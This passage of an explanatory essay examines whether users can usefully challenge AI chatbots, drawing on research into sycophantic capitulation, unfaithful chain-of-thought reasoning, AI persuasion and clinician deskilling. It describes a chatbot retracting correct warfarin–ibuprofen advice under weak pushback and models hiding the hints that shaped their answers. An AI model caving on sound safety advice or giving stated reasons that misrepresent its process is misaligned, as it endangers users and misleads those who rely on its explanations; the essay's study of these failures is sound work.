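Her challenge helped because it gave the chatbot a relevant fact it lacked. She can check the chatbot's reason against the leaflet in a box of amoxicillin, which also warns people with a penicillin allergy not to take the drug.

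Her father takes warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and he asks the chatbot whether he can take ibuprofen for his knee. The chatbot correctly advises against it, because the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding. He says he doesn't think that's right, since he has taken both before without trouble. The chatbot apologises and says that a few tablets should be fine.

He also offered a fact about himself, but it was very weak evidence. If a few days of both drugs caused a serious bleed in one person in a hundred, the other 99 could truthfully say what he said. Many current models would probably hold firm on a danger this well known, as a good pharmacist would. But if a model gives way, he is worse off than if he had never questioned it, because he now has the wrong answer and thinks he has checked it. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026)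 points out that a user who doubts a correct answer is the person least equipped to notice that its retraction is wrong.

### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

Matilda couldn't give Derek any reasons for his diagnosis, whereas a chatbot can give reasons for almost anything. But those reasons may not be what led it to its answer. To test this, researchers slip a hint towards a particular answer into a question and check whether the model's chain of thought mentions it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports that in experiments by Turpin and colleagues in 2023 and by Chen and colleagues in 2025, models frequently based their answers on the hint without saying so. In Chen and colleagues' tests, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used only about a quarter of the time.

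Other researchers edit the chain of thought, for instance by inserting a mistake, and check whether the answer changes. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues found signs that it often didn't, especially in larger models. In 2026, Boppana and colleagues reported that models can keep writing out reasoning long after their answer is settled.

In 2025, Emmons and colleagues found that a model's stated reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer. For example, a model that can't do a long calculation in one step has to use the intermediate results it writes down. This suggests that stated reasoning is least reliable when the model could have answered at once. A justification that a user requests afterwards deserves even less confidence, because the model writes it after giving the answer.

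People also misreport their reasons. In an experiment that Nisbett and Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair furthest to the right. None mentioned its position when asked why they had chosen it. A doctor's explanation may likewise leave out something that influenced her, such as a similar patient she saw that morning.

For many purposes, though, it doesn't matter where a reason came from. If a chatbot's stated reason is that amoxicillin is a penicillin, the woman can check this, and it is a good reason to avoid the drug even if the model would have changed its suggestion after any objection. Faithfulness matters when a user can't check the reason and takes it as a sign that the system reached its answer in a sensible way. Derek would be in that position if he got a description of his scan from a chatbot. He couldn't judge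 Nancy's description either, but another oncologist could question her, and her training is some evidence that findings of that kind guide her diagnoses.

Even specialists may give a stated reason too much credit. Lack and colleagues cite a study in which some clinicians, shown explanations that conflicted with known medical facts, responded that "the model must know something I don't". They add that an explanation could describe a mistaken process with perfect accuracy without leading anyone to reject the mistake. They draw on a comparison by the philosopher Alex John London, who points out that doctors prescribe drugs that trials have shown to help patients, even when nobody fully understands how the drugs work. On this view, a doctor who doubts an AI system would do better to ask how it performed in trials than to ask it for its reasons.

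A user might ask for a source instead. When Alnasser and colleagues challenged the evidence for an answer, the models became more likely to keep their claim, by 9 percentage points for advice. Across all the challenges, the models supported their position with reasoning in 56% of replies and named a source in only 12%. They had no access to a search engine, so a chatbot that can link to a page should be better at providing sources.

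AI systems therefore meet the condition of answerability when users can check the reasons they give, but mostly fail it otherwise. It isn't clear whether this will improve. Developers can train models to disclose more, but a more capable model can answer more questions without needing the reasoning it displays.

### What the challenger knows

A patient's knowledge of her own history is as useful for challenging a chatbot as for challenging a doctor. Better models won't change this, because no model can take account of a rash that she hasn't mentioned and that isn't in its records.

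Expertise also helps people challenge AI. Lack and colleagues describe experiments by Xu and colleagues on diagnosing skin conditions. Laypeople who saw AI explanations showed more automation bias, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. But AI may make people worse at challenging it, by arguing more persuasively than they can and by leaving them out of practice.

The strongest evidence on persuasion is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). In its first three experiments, British participants rated a policy proposal, discussed it in writing with an AI model or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. On a 100-point scale, the debaters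 moved opinions 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and the AI models moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Debaters who practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their place were still less persuasive than it was.

In a fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, professional canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by about 21 pence.

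The AI seems to have won by supplying more information faster. It wrote nearly 300 words almost instantly, while a debater took a minute and a half to write about 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. This limit cut its checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Participants could hardly tell whether those claims were true. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants thought the persuader had made things up.

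These results don't show that a chatbot will talk its users out of every objection. The researchers instructed the models to persuade, and the topics were policies on which reasonable people disagree. The AI's effect also fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months in the first three experiments, and its effect on donations had disappeared when participants faced a new decision about four and a half months later. But people make many decisions right after the conversation, and a user who disputes a wrong answer may get new claims faster than she can check them.

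Shorter replies might therefore help the user, although Lee found that models need room to reconsider. A system could reason out of sight and then send her a few sentences she can check. No experiment described here has tested this in an argument with a user.

The evidence that AI use erodes skill is thinner. In the best-known study, published in 2025, Budzyń and colleagues followed 19 experienced endoscopists at four centres in Poland that had introduced an AI system for spotting adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. When the endoscopists worked without AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before the system arrived and in 22.4% in the three months after.

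The researchers did not assign patients at random, so a change in patients or workload may account for some of the fall. The study measured how well doctors worked without AI, not how well they caught its mistakes, but a doctor who finds fewer adenomas on her own will probably also notice fewer of those the system misses.

If the fall does reflect a loss of skill, better systems could make the problem worse, since people have less reason to practise a task that a machine does well. Hospitals could prevent some of this loss by having doctors do a share of examinations unaided. A challenger should know something relevant. Patients will still meet this condition through what they know about themselves, but professionals may not, because they have to keep using their knowledge to retain it.

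### Who answers for the result

A doctor may be sued or lose her licence for ignoring a sound objection or for giving in to a foolish request. A model has nothing at stake when it answers a particular patient, even though its developer may have to pay compensation, as Air Canada did, or may lose customers, and can train the model to behave differently.

In a hospital, a professional can still be accountable for how she uses the model's advice. Lack and colleagues explain that clinicians are held to the standard of what a reasonable physician would have done, including in their use of AI tools. The doctor is then like the airline captain who hears an objection and has to decide. This works only if she has the time and skill to question the output. Lack and colleagues worry that the human reviewer is becoming little more than a signatory, in which case she takes the blame for decisions she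 hardly made.

Someone using a chatbot at home usually has no such professional. When challenged, the models in Alnasser and colleagues' study referred the user to an outside authority, such as a doctor, in 57% of replies about health advice and 49% of those about legal advice. Matilda should have done something similar when she had only Nancy's word for the diagnosis. A referral is less useful to people who asked a chatbot because they couldn't get an appointment.

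AI systems thus fail the condition of accountability unless a person or company takes responsibility for the answer. The same would be true of a more capable model. Changes in the law could help, for example by making developers liable for advice their models give in fields where humans need a licence.

Challenging a chatbot also tends to help fewer people than challenging an expert. In Milgram's experiment, two people's refusal emboldened the volunteer who was watching, but most people talk to chatbots alone. No colleague is there to notice a bad answer, and another model may make the same mistake. A doctor who learns from a patient's objection may remember it when she sees the next patient, but a model usually keeps a correction only for the rest of the conversation, unless it stores memories for that user or the developer trains on the exchange. Even if Wu had known enough to convince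 his app that fomesafen kills sesame, the next sesame farmer to ask would probably have received the same spraying plan.
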